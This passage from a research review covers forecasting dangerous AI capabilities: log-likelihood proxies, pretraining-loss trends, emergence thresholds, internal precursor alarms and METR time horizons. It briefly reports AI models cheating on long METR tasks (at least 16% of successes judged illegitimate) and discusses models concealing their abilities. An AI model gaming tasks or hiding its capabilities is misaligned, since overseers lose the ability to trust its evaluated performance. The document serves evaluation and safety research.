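| Weighted likelihood of an expert solution (an earlier method, rBridge) | 0.33 |
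| One proxy metric | 0.54 |
| Three proxy metrics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80, combined by a trained ranker | 0.81 |

General loss is a weak indicator of which of these models reasons better. More surprisingly, rBridge did no better, even though it also scores an expert's solution. The likelihood of a good solution was a weak signal by itself, and the improvement came from combining it with other information about how the model predicts.

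A correlation of 0.81 helps to rank two models by strength, but not to judge whether either is close to a capability threshold. Patel and colleagues also tested forecasts, predicting the final accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from the first eighteenth of its training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points for forecasts based on their proxies, 5.9 for those based on loss and 5.5 for those based on computation. These tests used only easier multiple-choice benchmarks, and the proxies gave the best forecast on five of the ten benchmarks. Nobody has shown that the method can forecast accuracy on the hard problems, and Patel and colleagues did not test tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

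The need for known scores is a problem for dangerous-capability evaluations, because the evaluator can learn which statistics matter only from tasks on which models already differ. These could be milder tasks from the same field, such as AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, but no one has tested whether the weights learned there would carry over to a full attack.

### What changes when the task is dangerous

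Many different texts can solve the same dangerous task, so the probability of one reference solution is only a lower limit on the model's chance of success, and often too low to be useful. If a model gives each token of a 500-token attack script a typical probability of 95%, the probability of the exact script is about one in 140 billion. The same model might still write a working script half the time, with different variable names and in a different order.

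The trend in a reference solution's probability can mislead, as well as its level. If the reference script is in one programming language and a later model tends to write in another, the reference can become less probable even as the model becomes more dangerous. Averaging over many reference solutions would help. Scoring only the decisive details, such as the name of the function that contains the flaw, would also help, but the evaluator must then know in advance which details are decisive.

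Reference solutions for dangerous tasks are also hazardous to have. To measure the log-likelihood of instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible, somebody has to write working instructions and store them where evaluators can use them. Substituting a harmless text, such as a protocol for a safe organism, avoids the hazard but makes the score, already an indirect measure of dangerous capability, even less direct. If the reference text leaks into training data, the model may memorise it, which raises the log-likelihood without any gain in skill. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suspected that benchmark questions in the training data might explain why results for the INCITE model family stood out from the rest.

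For the most advanced abilities, there may be no expert text to score. Nobody had planned a route through AISI's Zero Energy network before the Astra models found one. An evaluator could now score a transcript of a successful run with older models to check whether its log-likelihood had been rising beforehand. That would be a useful test of the method, but it would come too late to warn of this ability.

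Current models usually reason at length before they answer, which complicates the score further. If $r$ stands for a stretch of reasoning, the probability of the answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

Measuring the correct answer's probability immediately after the question ignores any reasoning the model would do first. A model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.1% at that point and 60% after two pages of working. The evaluator can let the model write out its reasoning many times, measure the correct answer's probability after each attempt, and take the average. This is more informative than marking each answer right or wrong. But if only one line of reasoning in 10,000 makes the correct answer likely, the evaluator still needs thousands of attempts.

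Tasks with many actions raise a similar problem. An evaluator can give a model the record of an expert's attack and measure the probability the model assigns to each command, given the expert's earlier ones. As with a prepared starting point, the model never has to recover from its own mistakes, so it can score well even if it would lose track of the task within an hour when working alone.

Outside evaluators may not be able to calculate the probability of a correct answer. Raza and colleagues note that some commercial services return probabilities only for the few most likely tokens at each position, and others return none. If a service lists the top five and the reference token is not among them, the evaluator learns only that its probability is no higher than that of the fifth. This hides the low probabilities where an early signal would appear. The usual fallback is to score the text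 that the model generates, but Raza and colleagues advise against pooling those scores with likelihood scores, because the same model can score differently under the two methods. Log-likelihood proxies are therefore mainly available to developers, people with special access, and anyone testing open-weight models.

Forum discussions of these smooth curves have raised the more basic objection that, although it is clear which tokens to score for a sum, nobody has identified a log-likelihood curve that would predict a model's ability to hide what it can do, or to take over the software inside a graphics chip. The probability a model assigns to a story about deception mostly measures its familiarity with such stories. One proposal is to look for reversals instead, treating it as a warning sign if the log-likelihood of some alarming behaviour rises steadily with scale and then starts to fall. That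 could catch a model that has begun to conceal something. However, training a model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its training data could cause the same fall, so the test would need models that differ only in scale.

### OpenAI's loss record and forecasts by date

The most widely discussed log-likelihood in late 2026 was OpenAI's pretraining loss, which is not tied to any task. In November, Pachocki published a record of this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain at METR calculate that the loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as the earlier rate of 0.022 a year.

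A change like this makes forecasts by date unreliable. At the newer rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the older rate. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A developer whose model is at 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's mathematics breakthroughs began, would reach 0.70 in 2.7 years at the older rate and in under five months at the newer one.

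Testing schedules have the same problem. A developer that evaluates its models every six months would have seen loss fall by about 0.01 between tests before 2026. At the newer rate, it falls by 0.08, as much as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Testing whenever loss has fallen by a set amount would adjust the schedule automatically, but the developer would have to run tests seven times as often.

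Loss also has an advantage over training computation as a trigger, because it reflects better training methods as well as more computation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus of METR making this point and supports loss as one measure among others.

It is less clear that dangerous abilities sped up along with the fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers noted in December that two broad indices of capability show no matching break in trend. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the gap. The fast rate of 0.156 a year also may not last. If gw is right that two years of delayed pretraining work arrived at once, that rate reflects a temporary catch-up, and extending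 it in a straight line would predict the next threshold too early.

Models with the same loss can also differ in ability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues describe evidence that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size and design. Patel and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues that found large differences in ability between models with nearly identical loss. Developers use different data in any case, so OpenAI's 0.76 can't serve as an alert level for another company. Kaplan has published a loss curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time, but comparing the companies properly would require scoring both sets of models on the same text.

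According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposes that each developer adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Lorica reports two of Anthropic's concerns, that developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

Open-weight models provide an estimate of the size of that gap. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) compared reasoning models whose pretrained versions had the same loss. Over time, a combined index of their benchmark scores still rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on web text. He is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' models.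 If it does, an alert based only on pretraining loss would miss about half of the progress, and would not go off if a developer improved its models only through reinforcement learning.

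## Jumps that continuous metrics do not remove, and signals inside the model

An alert based on pretraining loss gives the most warning when the dangerous ability improves whenever loss does. But some abilities stay at zero for a long stretch of training while loss falls, and continuous scores of those abilities stay flat too. Changing the metric can't give early warning of these abilities, so some researchers look for early signs of them inside the network.

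### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on twelve tasks. On most tasks, the three models followed different curves when scores were plotted against training computation. They followed the same curve when scores were plotted against loss, so a small model trained for a long time performed like a larger one with the same loss.

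On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until loss reached about 2.2, and then rose. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. If guessing counts as zero, the pattern is

$$\text{performance}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

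where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $\eta$ is the threshold, and $f$ rises as $L$ falls.

On the two exams, the researchers also measured the Brier score and the probability that models assigned to the correct option. Both metrics showed the same tipping point as accuracy, apart from early gains in Brier score that left models no better than a uniform guess.

Du and colleagues used the same reasoning to question a result from the 2023 paper on emergent abilities, in which jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. They inferred that the paper had divided each score by the number of options $K$. A uniform guess then scores $(K-1)/K^2$, which is 0.25 for two options and 0.16 for five. Only the largest LaMDA model beat that baseline on the four tasks shown. If the inference is right, much of the smooth improvement came from models that still could not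 distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

Scores climb gradually once loss falls below 2.2, so the curve bends there rather than jumping. An evaluator who tests saved copies of the model often enough would see the ability while it was still weak. But scores at losses above 2.2 show no sign that the bend is coming.

### Using a loss threshold on another task

A known threshold would be useful because loss is predictable. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, a developer whose model has a loss of 2.38 needs about five times the computation to reach 2.2. If hacking ability began at 2.2, the developer would know roughly how large a training run it could do before needing safeguards.

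However, developers can learn a threshold only from models that have already crossed it, so a developer at the frontier would have to borrow one from an easier task. The four tasks with a threshold near 2.2 offer some support for this approach, but they consist of two exams and one set of mathematics problems in two languages, which is a narrow basis for a general rule. RACE, a reading exam with much the same format as MMLU, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect it was easier. A threshold learned on one hacking task may therefore hold for another that is about equally hard, but nobody knows how to judge that difficulty before a model succeeds.

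The threshold also depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. Du and colleagues suggest scoring all models on one public text and correcting for vocabulary size, but that may not be enough. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues continued to train a Llama 2 model, either on Basque alone or on Basque with 20% English. The two versions reached almost the same loss on new Basque text, but the version with some English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar gain. Training on Basque alone had destroyed most of the model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, and this damage did not show up in the loss on Basque text.

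### Repeated training runs that end in two groups

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The share of models that succeeded rose fairly gradually with size, but the most common score jumped. A developer who trains only one model at each size may therefore see a sudden jump or a nearly straight line, depending on luck.

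The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst token in each answer. They also appeared in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. To avoid training it from scratch 80 times, the researchers randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored near 0% on MMLU and the rest scored at least 25%. The loss on MMLU answers also formed more than one group (a statistical test rejected a single group with p < 0.001), but the general training loss formed only one.

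The Qwen result is weaker evidence about knowledge than it looks. Random guessing scores 25% on average, so a model near 0% has usually failed to give valid answers. Much of the split between runs depended on whether a run had relearned the multiple-choice format. A dangerous-capability evaluation can have the same problem if a model must use an unfamiliar tool to show any hacking skill.

Because runs differ by chance, developers might also get earlier warning by training several small models. Suppose 5% of runs learn a skill at a small size and 80% learn it at a larger size. A developer who trains one small model will probably not see the skill, but one who trains 20 has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. If each small run uses a hundredth of the final model's computation, all 20 together use 20% as much computation as the final model. Even if all 20 fail, the upper bound on the share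 of runs that learn the skill at that size is still 14%.

Training more copies of a model can give warning only if the model is large enough to learn the skill. In the addition experiments, no one-layer model succeeded on the longer sums, however wide it was, and successful runs appeared abruptly when the researchers increased the depth to three layers.

### How much of the metric explanation survives

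Berti and colleagues raise another objection to the 2023 paper's arithmetic results. The paper added test questions and found that even small GPT-3 models scored above chance, but it also switched the accuracy axis from a linear to a logarithmic scale. On some sums, accuracy still rose from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size, and the logarithmic axis made this look like steady progress. The objection shows that the jump was large, but not that it was unpredictable. An evaluator can still forecast from a curve that is regular on a logarithmic scale, provided they can measure its low end.

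The metric explanation accounts less easily for jumps in the loss itself. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it began to learn them, and the transition also appeared in the loss on held-out text. The proposed explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where doing so reduces the loss most. If the same happens with security write-ups, a developer could cause a jump in a model's hacking knowledge by slightly increasing the share of write-ups in the training data.

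There is also evidence for gradual change. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any benchmark. But these curves combine models with many training recipes, so they could look smooth even if each developer saw a jump at a different model size. Similarly, the share of successful addition runs rose gradually even though individual runs jumped.

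Schaeffer and colleagues can still argue that all-or-nothing scoring produced many of the reported jumps, and rescoring remains an easy check, though their critics can argue that some jumps remain after it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, accepts both points. Knowing that the average over a hundred very large models would have changed smoothly is little help to a developer about to train just one.

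### A simple circuit can form before the ability

Current language models process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which select earlier tokens and carry information from them to the current token. Heads specialise during training. One might learn to select the previous token, and another to find the subject of a sentence.

The best-studied ability that depends on such heads is induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a document mentions "Dr Okafor" and later contains "Dr", a model capable of induction predicts "Okafor", even if it never saw the name in training. It needs two heads that work in sequence:

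- A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, adds to each token information about the one before it. "Okafor" now carries the information that it follows "Dr".
- An induction head, in a later layer, starts from the second "Dr", searches for a token that follows an earlier "Dr", finds "Okafor" and raises its probability.

The induction head can't work until the previous-token head has formed, so the previous-token head is a precursor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a supporting experiment by Olsson and colleagues, who changed the design of their models so that information about the preceding token was available without a separate head. One-layer models, which normally never develop this way of using context, then did so, and deeper models developed it earlier.

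Internal changes have come before improvements in test scores in other cases too. The review describes language models whose attention heads learned to follow grammatical structure before the models' scores on a grammar test improved. It also describes grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. In networks that learned modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces), the circuit for the general solution grew gradually while the test score stayed flat. In nearly all such studies, researchers examined the finished circuit and then looked for traces of it in earlier saved copies of the model. The studies therefore show that warning signs were present, but they don't show that anyone would have known where to look for them in advance.

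An ability can also depend on a circuit that forms without warning. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied the open Pythia models in five sizes, with ten random seeds for each. On a task that required copying a number from earlier in the text, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply. The timing of the jump varied by seed, though it tended to come sooner in larger models. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first saved copy with the ability and imposed them on the copy before it. This restored most of the missing performance, which is strong evidence that the patterns were the bottleneck. But the patterns and the ability formed between the same two saved copies, so an evaluator watching those copies would have had no lead time. The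 copies were 1,000 training steps apart for most of training.

### Forecasting when induction will arrive

The settings of a training run already predict roughly when induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the number of training steps as

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the number of text passages the model processes in each step and $C$ is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, induction heads should form after about 2,800 steps. Converted into tokens, the predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, over models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. But the equation gives the same answer for every run with the same settings.

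Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the remaining differences between runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language with repeated passages, using identical settings but different seeds. Howe counted induction as present once a model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 units of log-likelihood, a factor of about seven in probability, on two consecutive tests. The models met this criterion between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm, set to go off when the score for a previous-token head in the first layer reached 0.10, went off earlier.

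Runs with earlier alarms also developed induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995). The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time the ability took to appear. Howe compared this with an alarm based on training loss, using the loss level that worked best in hindsight. The loss alarm had the same rank correlation, but it was detecting the jump as it happened, with a median lead of 50 steps and a worst case of 25 steps late.

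Even that comparison probably overstates how well average loss would reveal a dangerous skill. Repetition is common in Howe's artificial language, so learning to copy noticeably lowers the average loss. In ordinary training data, a dangerous skill might matter for one token in a million. If the loss on those tokens fell from 10 to 0.1, the average loss would fall by only about 0.00001.

Howe used 15 of the runs to turn the alarm into a forecast that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps later. Induction appeared within that window in all 15 other runs. Howe then published the rule before training models with new configurations. The forecast was right for all 10 runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data, and for 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

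The fixed window failed to describe runs that learned at a different pace. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the parameters, made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long. But over 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the way to the ability, with a median of 84%. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a multiple:

$$t_{\text{ability}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

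The new window ran from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, so an alarm at step 10,000 would predict induction between steps 11,100 and 13,600. In another blind test, at a new learning rate, all five runs fell within the window. Howe has no tested explanation for why the fraction is so stable, so it is risky to assume the same value for another ability.

### Testing alarms on runs where the ability cannot form

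Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, because an alarm that goes off in every training run would have a perfect detection record if tested only on runs where the ability arrives. Ten were trained on the same language without any repetition, so there was nothing to copy, and the other five had only one layer. The previous-token alarm did not go off in any of them.

This was an easy test, because in that language a previous-token head is useful only for induction. Howe then designed a "trap" language in which the preceding token also helps predict the next one. Previous-token heads now formed whether or not the model could learn induction, and the alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs.

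The remedy was to require both a previous-token head and a small advantage on repeated text at the same test. The small advantage also triggered briefly at the wrong time in 2 of the 10 trap-language runs that did develop induction, so neither sign was reliable alone. Together they gave no false alarms in blocked runs in either language.

| Alarm and language | Rank correlation with arrival | Median lead | False alarms in blocked runs |
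|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss, simple language | 0.977 | 50 steps | not reported |
| Previous-token head, simple language | 0.977 | 975 steps | 0 of 15 |
| Previous-token head, trap language | not reported | not reported | 10 of 10 |
| Both signs together, trap language | 1.000 | 1,900 steps | 0 of 10 |

An alarm for hacking could easily have the same problem. Suppose researchers found a circuit that tracks how data moves through a program, and every model able to write exploits had it. Models that are good at programming but can't write exploits would probably have it too. An alarm based on that circuit would go off for nearly every new coding model, and developers would soon ignore it.

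Howe calls the combined alarm's false-alarm rate "certified" because the alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. By the calculation used for runs of failures, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.7%. At that rate, a developer monitoring 20 abilities with independent alarms would have an 84% chance of at least one false alarm per training run if none of the abilities was developing.

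Researchers need to report lead time and false alarms together because improving one can worsen the other. In a separate set of 466 grokking runs, Howe built a forecaster that combined several signals and gave a median lead of 10,400 steps with few false alarms. Its lead fell sharply under a different training method, which disrupted the signals that had kept false alarms down. A simpler measure of what the network had learned kept its lead under the new method but was more prone to false alarms.

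*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) found a similar gap between detection and warning on a much shorter timescale. It tested alarms that use a model's internal activity to predict when its text will get stuck in a loop. On a Mistral model, the alarms detected 99% of the failures, but the median first alarm came after the loop had begun. On Apertus and Llama models, more than half of the alarms came in time. An evaluator could not tell from the detection rates alone which alarms were useful as warnings.

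### From two-layer models to cyberattacks

Some evidence suggests that Howe's precursor also comes first in larger models. In saved copies from three families of public models, previous-token heads generally appeared before induction. One OLMo-2 model had the head but not induction after 1 billion training tokens, and had both in the next copy examined, at 21 billion, so the lead could have been anything up to 20 billion tokens. Howe could not use these copies to test forecasts for individual runs, because they included only one run for each configuration.

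An internal alarm is much harder to build for cyberattack than for induction. Researchers understood the induction circuit before Howe built an alarm for it, but nobody has identified a circuit that must form before a model can break into a network. There may not be one, since a break-in combines many skills and a model can succeed by different routes. The alternative is to search for any internal signal that happens to precede the ability. Howe tried this in the grokking experiments, where a general-purpose signal that seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning failed its confirmation test. The signal had mostly reflected which training method Howe used.

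Blocked runs are difficult at this scale too, because a frontier developer usually trains one model of a given kind and can't afford a second that lacks the ability. Smaller blocked models are more realistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by O'Brien and colleagues, who removed material related to biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. The researchers wanted safer models, but the same method could supply blocked runs for testing an alarm.

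These forecasts also cover only pretraining. An alarm calibrated on pretraining may not work during reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan notes, teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A pretrained model might already contain all the circuits it needs for an attack but learn to use them together only during reinforcement learning.

Even if Howe's result carried over exactly, the lead would be short in calendar time. In a 90-day training run, the alarm would go off about 14 days before an ability that arrived on the last day, and about three days before one that arrived on day 20. A developer could use that time to pause the run and test the model more thoroughly, but probably not to build the security that a dangerous model would need.

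## Putting many tasks on one scale and extending the trend

Alarms inside a network monitor a single training run, so they give days or weeks of warning. To get months or years, evaluators need a measure they can follow across many generations of models. A single task works poorly because its score changes only during the few generations when models go from almost always failing to almost always passing. A set of tasks of graded difficulty, like AISI's four levels of cyber tasks, stays informative for longer.

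In 2024, METR set out to build such a measure in an example protocol for testing whether an AI system could carry out harmful projects without human help. It wanted the measure to be continuous and "evenly-spaced" so that developers could forecast it and use its units to state a safety buffer, the distance between an alert threshold and the capability threshold.

### Why graded tasks give a smoother score

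Take seven invented tasks with difficulties from 1 to 7. A model's chance of completing a task depends on the gap between its ability $a$ and the task's difficulty $d$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(a-d)}}$$

| Model's ability | Success on the task of difficulty 6 | Average number of tasks completed, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 12% | 4.5 |
| 6 | 50% | 5.5 |
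| 7 | 88% | 6.4 |

On the single task, most of the rise comes in the last two rows. The total rises by one task per row until the last row, where it starts to slow because the set has no harder tasks. This is the beginning of saturation, when models score so high that a test no longer measures improvement. The even spacing of difficulties matters as much as the number of tasks. If five of the seven tasks had a difficulty of 6, the total would jump almost as sharply as the single-task score does.

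METR approximated even spacing by sorting tasks according to how long they take a person. Level 0 contains tasks of one to four minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long, up to level 6, with tasks of 64 to 256 hours. The evaluator averages the model's success rates within each level and adds the averages to get a total $S$. The score in hours is then

$$H = \frac{4^{S}}{60}$$

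A model that succeeds on all level 0 tasks and on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks in the next four levels has a total of 3.34 and a score of 1.7 hours. Because each level has a fixed weight, an evaluator can add tasks to a level without changing the expected score or having to move the thresholds.

METR had not tested whether this score rises smoothly with computation, and it called human working time "not a great metric" of difficulty for models. But it cautiously estimated that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after training with four times the computation.

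### From human working time to a time horizon

METR's current method keeps human time but replaces the levels with a fitted curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled contractors do each task as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The model then attempts every task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

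$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on tasks that take a person $t$ minutes. A stronger model has a larger $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%:

$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}, \qquad t_{80} = 2^{(\alpha - 1.39)/\beta}$$

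Neither is the time the model spends working, which is usually much shorter.

Two hypothetical models, released eight months apart, both have $\beta = 0.6$. The older has $\alpha = 3.6$ and the newer has $\alpha = 4.8$.

| Time a human expert needs | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 77% | 92% |
| 64 minutes | 50% | 77% |
| 4.3 hours | 23% | 50% |
| 17 hours | 8% | 23% |
| 34 hours | 5% | 14% |

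The 50% horizon has grown from 64 minutes to 4.3 hours in eight months, doubling every four months. Suppose a developer is worried about attacks that would take an expert 34 hours. At this pace, the 50% horizon would reach that length in another year, after three more doublings, and the 80% horizon, now 52 minutes, would reach it in about 21 months.

Both dates are too late for some attackers who can make repeated attempts. The newer model already succeeds in 14% of attempts at 34-hour tasks, and if each attempt had that chance independently, ten attempts at one target would succeed at least once 78% of the time. But GPT-5's chance of success varied by task. Its horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, the only group where retries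 help.

### METR's figures and the top of the range

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a commentary that draws on METR's data file, lists these values:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours |

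METR's fit to models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. The trend is much more certain than the position of any recent model on it. Opus 4.6, for example, could have been anywhere from about the level of Opus 4.5 to well beyond that of Mythos Preview.

These intervals are wide because the suite has few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Long tasks also have weaker human baselines because few people finish them. Like AISI's oldest cyber range, the scale stopped distinguishing the strongest models around the time developers most needed it to.

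Cheating makes the top of the range even harder to interpret. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the recorded successes illegitimate. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR endorsed none of these figures, and the lowest and highest are 19 months of progress apart if the horizon doubles every 129 days.

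*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

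### Does a doubling always mean the same thing?

A straight trend is useful only if equal steps on the scale correspond to roughly equal improvements. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task was for the models and compared that with how long it took people, without assuming a linear relation. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

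Metavert puts the best models' time horizon at about 4 minutes in early 2024 and 15 to 30 minutes by the end of that year. Much of that growth fell in the flat stretch, so it took less real improvement than the number of doublings suggests. Today's models are far above 30 minutes, where the relation looked close to straight, but the data contain too few very long tasks to rule out another flat stretch, in which a small improvement could raise horizons sharply.

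The human times are uncertain as well. About 29% of the tasks had no usable measurement, so METR used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

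An error like that doesn't change the slope, but it can still make a forecast wrong. If a developer knows from other evidence that a dangerous attack takes an expert 40 hours, and every horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the predicted date is wrong by about five months at METR's pace. Checks against earlier versions of the scale are more reassuring. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, the new horizons generally fell within the old intervals.

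### Joining benchmarks that different models took

Many evaluations lack data on how long their tasks take humans, and few models have been run on all of them. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for exams, can still put the results on one scale. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, so an examiner can compare students who answered different questions.

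Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies this idea to whole benchmarks. Each model $m$ has an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $k_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise with ability around that point. When the slope is steep, a small difference in ability produces a large difference in score, so the benchmark can measure progress over fewer generations of models than one with a gentle slope.

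Three invented models show how sparse results link up, taking both slopes as 1:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Model B | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| Model C | not tested | 50% | 2 |

If model A's ability is set at 0, its score of 50% on X puts the difficulty of X at 0 too. Model B's 73% on X then gives it an ability of 1, and its 27% on Y gives Y a difficulty of 2. Model C scored 50% on Y, so its ability is also 2. Models A and C have no test in common, yet the method places C two units above A and predicts that A would score 12% on Y.

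The comparison between models A and C is only as reliable as the scores of model B, which links them. Suppose B's developer had trained it on questions resembling those in Y, and it scored 50% there instead of 27%. Y would then appear to have a difficulty of 1, and C would lose half its lead over A even though its own results had not changed. With many models and benchmarks, one misleading score distorts the scale less, but an industry-wide practice, such as training for popular tests, would distort it throughout.

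Time horizons are a special case of the same theory, in which human working time is used as a proxy for difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian note that Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to any outside quantity, but that its units are harder to interpret. A horizon of 34 hours at least suggests what kind of attack might be possible. An index value has no such meaning until somebody observes what models at that level can do, and pretraining loss has the same problem.

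### Forecasting from other developers' models

A trend over release dates reflects how fast companies have been spending and improving, and that pace can change. A scale that links ability to training computation might let a developer forecast its next model's ability from how much computation it plans to use.

In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed using existing models to predict scores on harder tasks, a method they called observational scaling laws. They reduced the benchmark scores of many public models to a few underlying measures of ability. Within each model family, these measures rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, though some families gain more ability than others from the same computation. An S-shaped curve then converts ability into a predicted score on the harder task. Pooling families gives far more data points than using one developer's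 models, but fitting the curve still requires some models that have begun to succeed on the harder task.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked a question closer to a safety team's: how well could a model with a given amount of pretraining computation perform after good further training? They used about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly evaluated models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a boundary that 98% of models should fall below:

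$$q(C) = y_0 + \frac{h}{1 + e^{-(a + b \log_{10} C)}}$$

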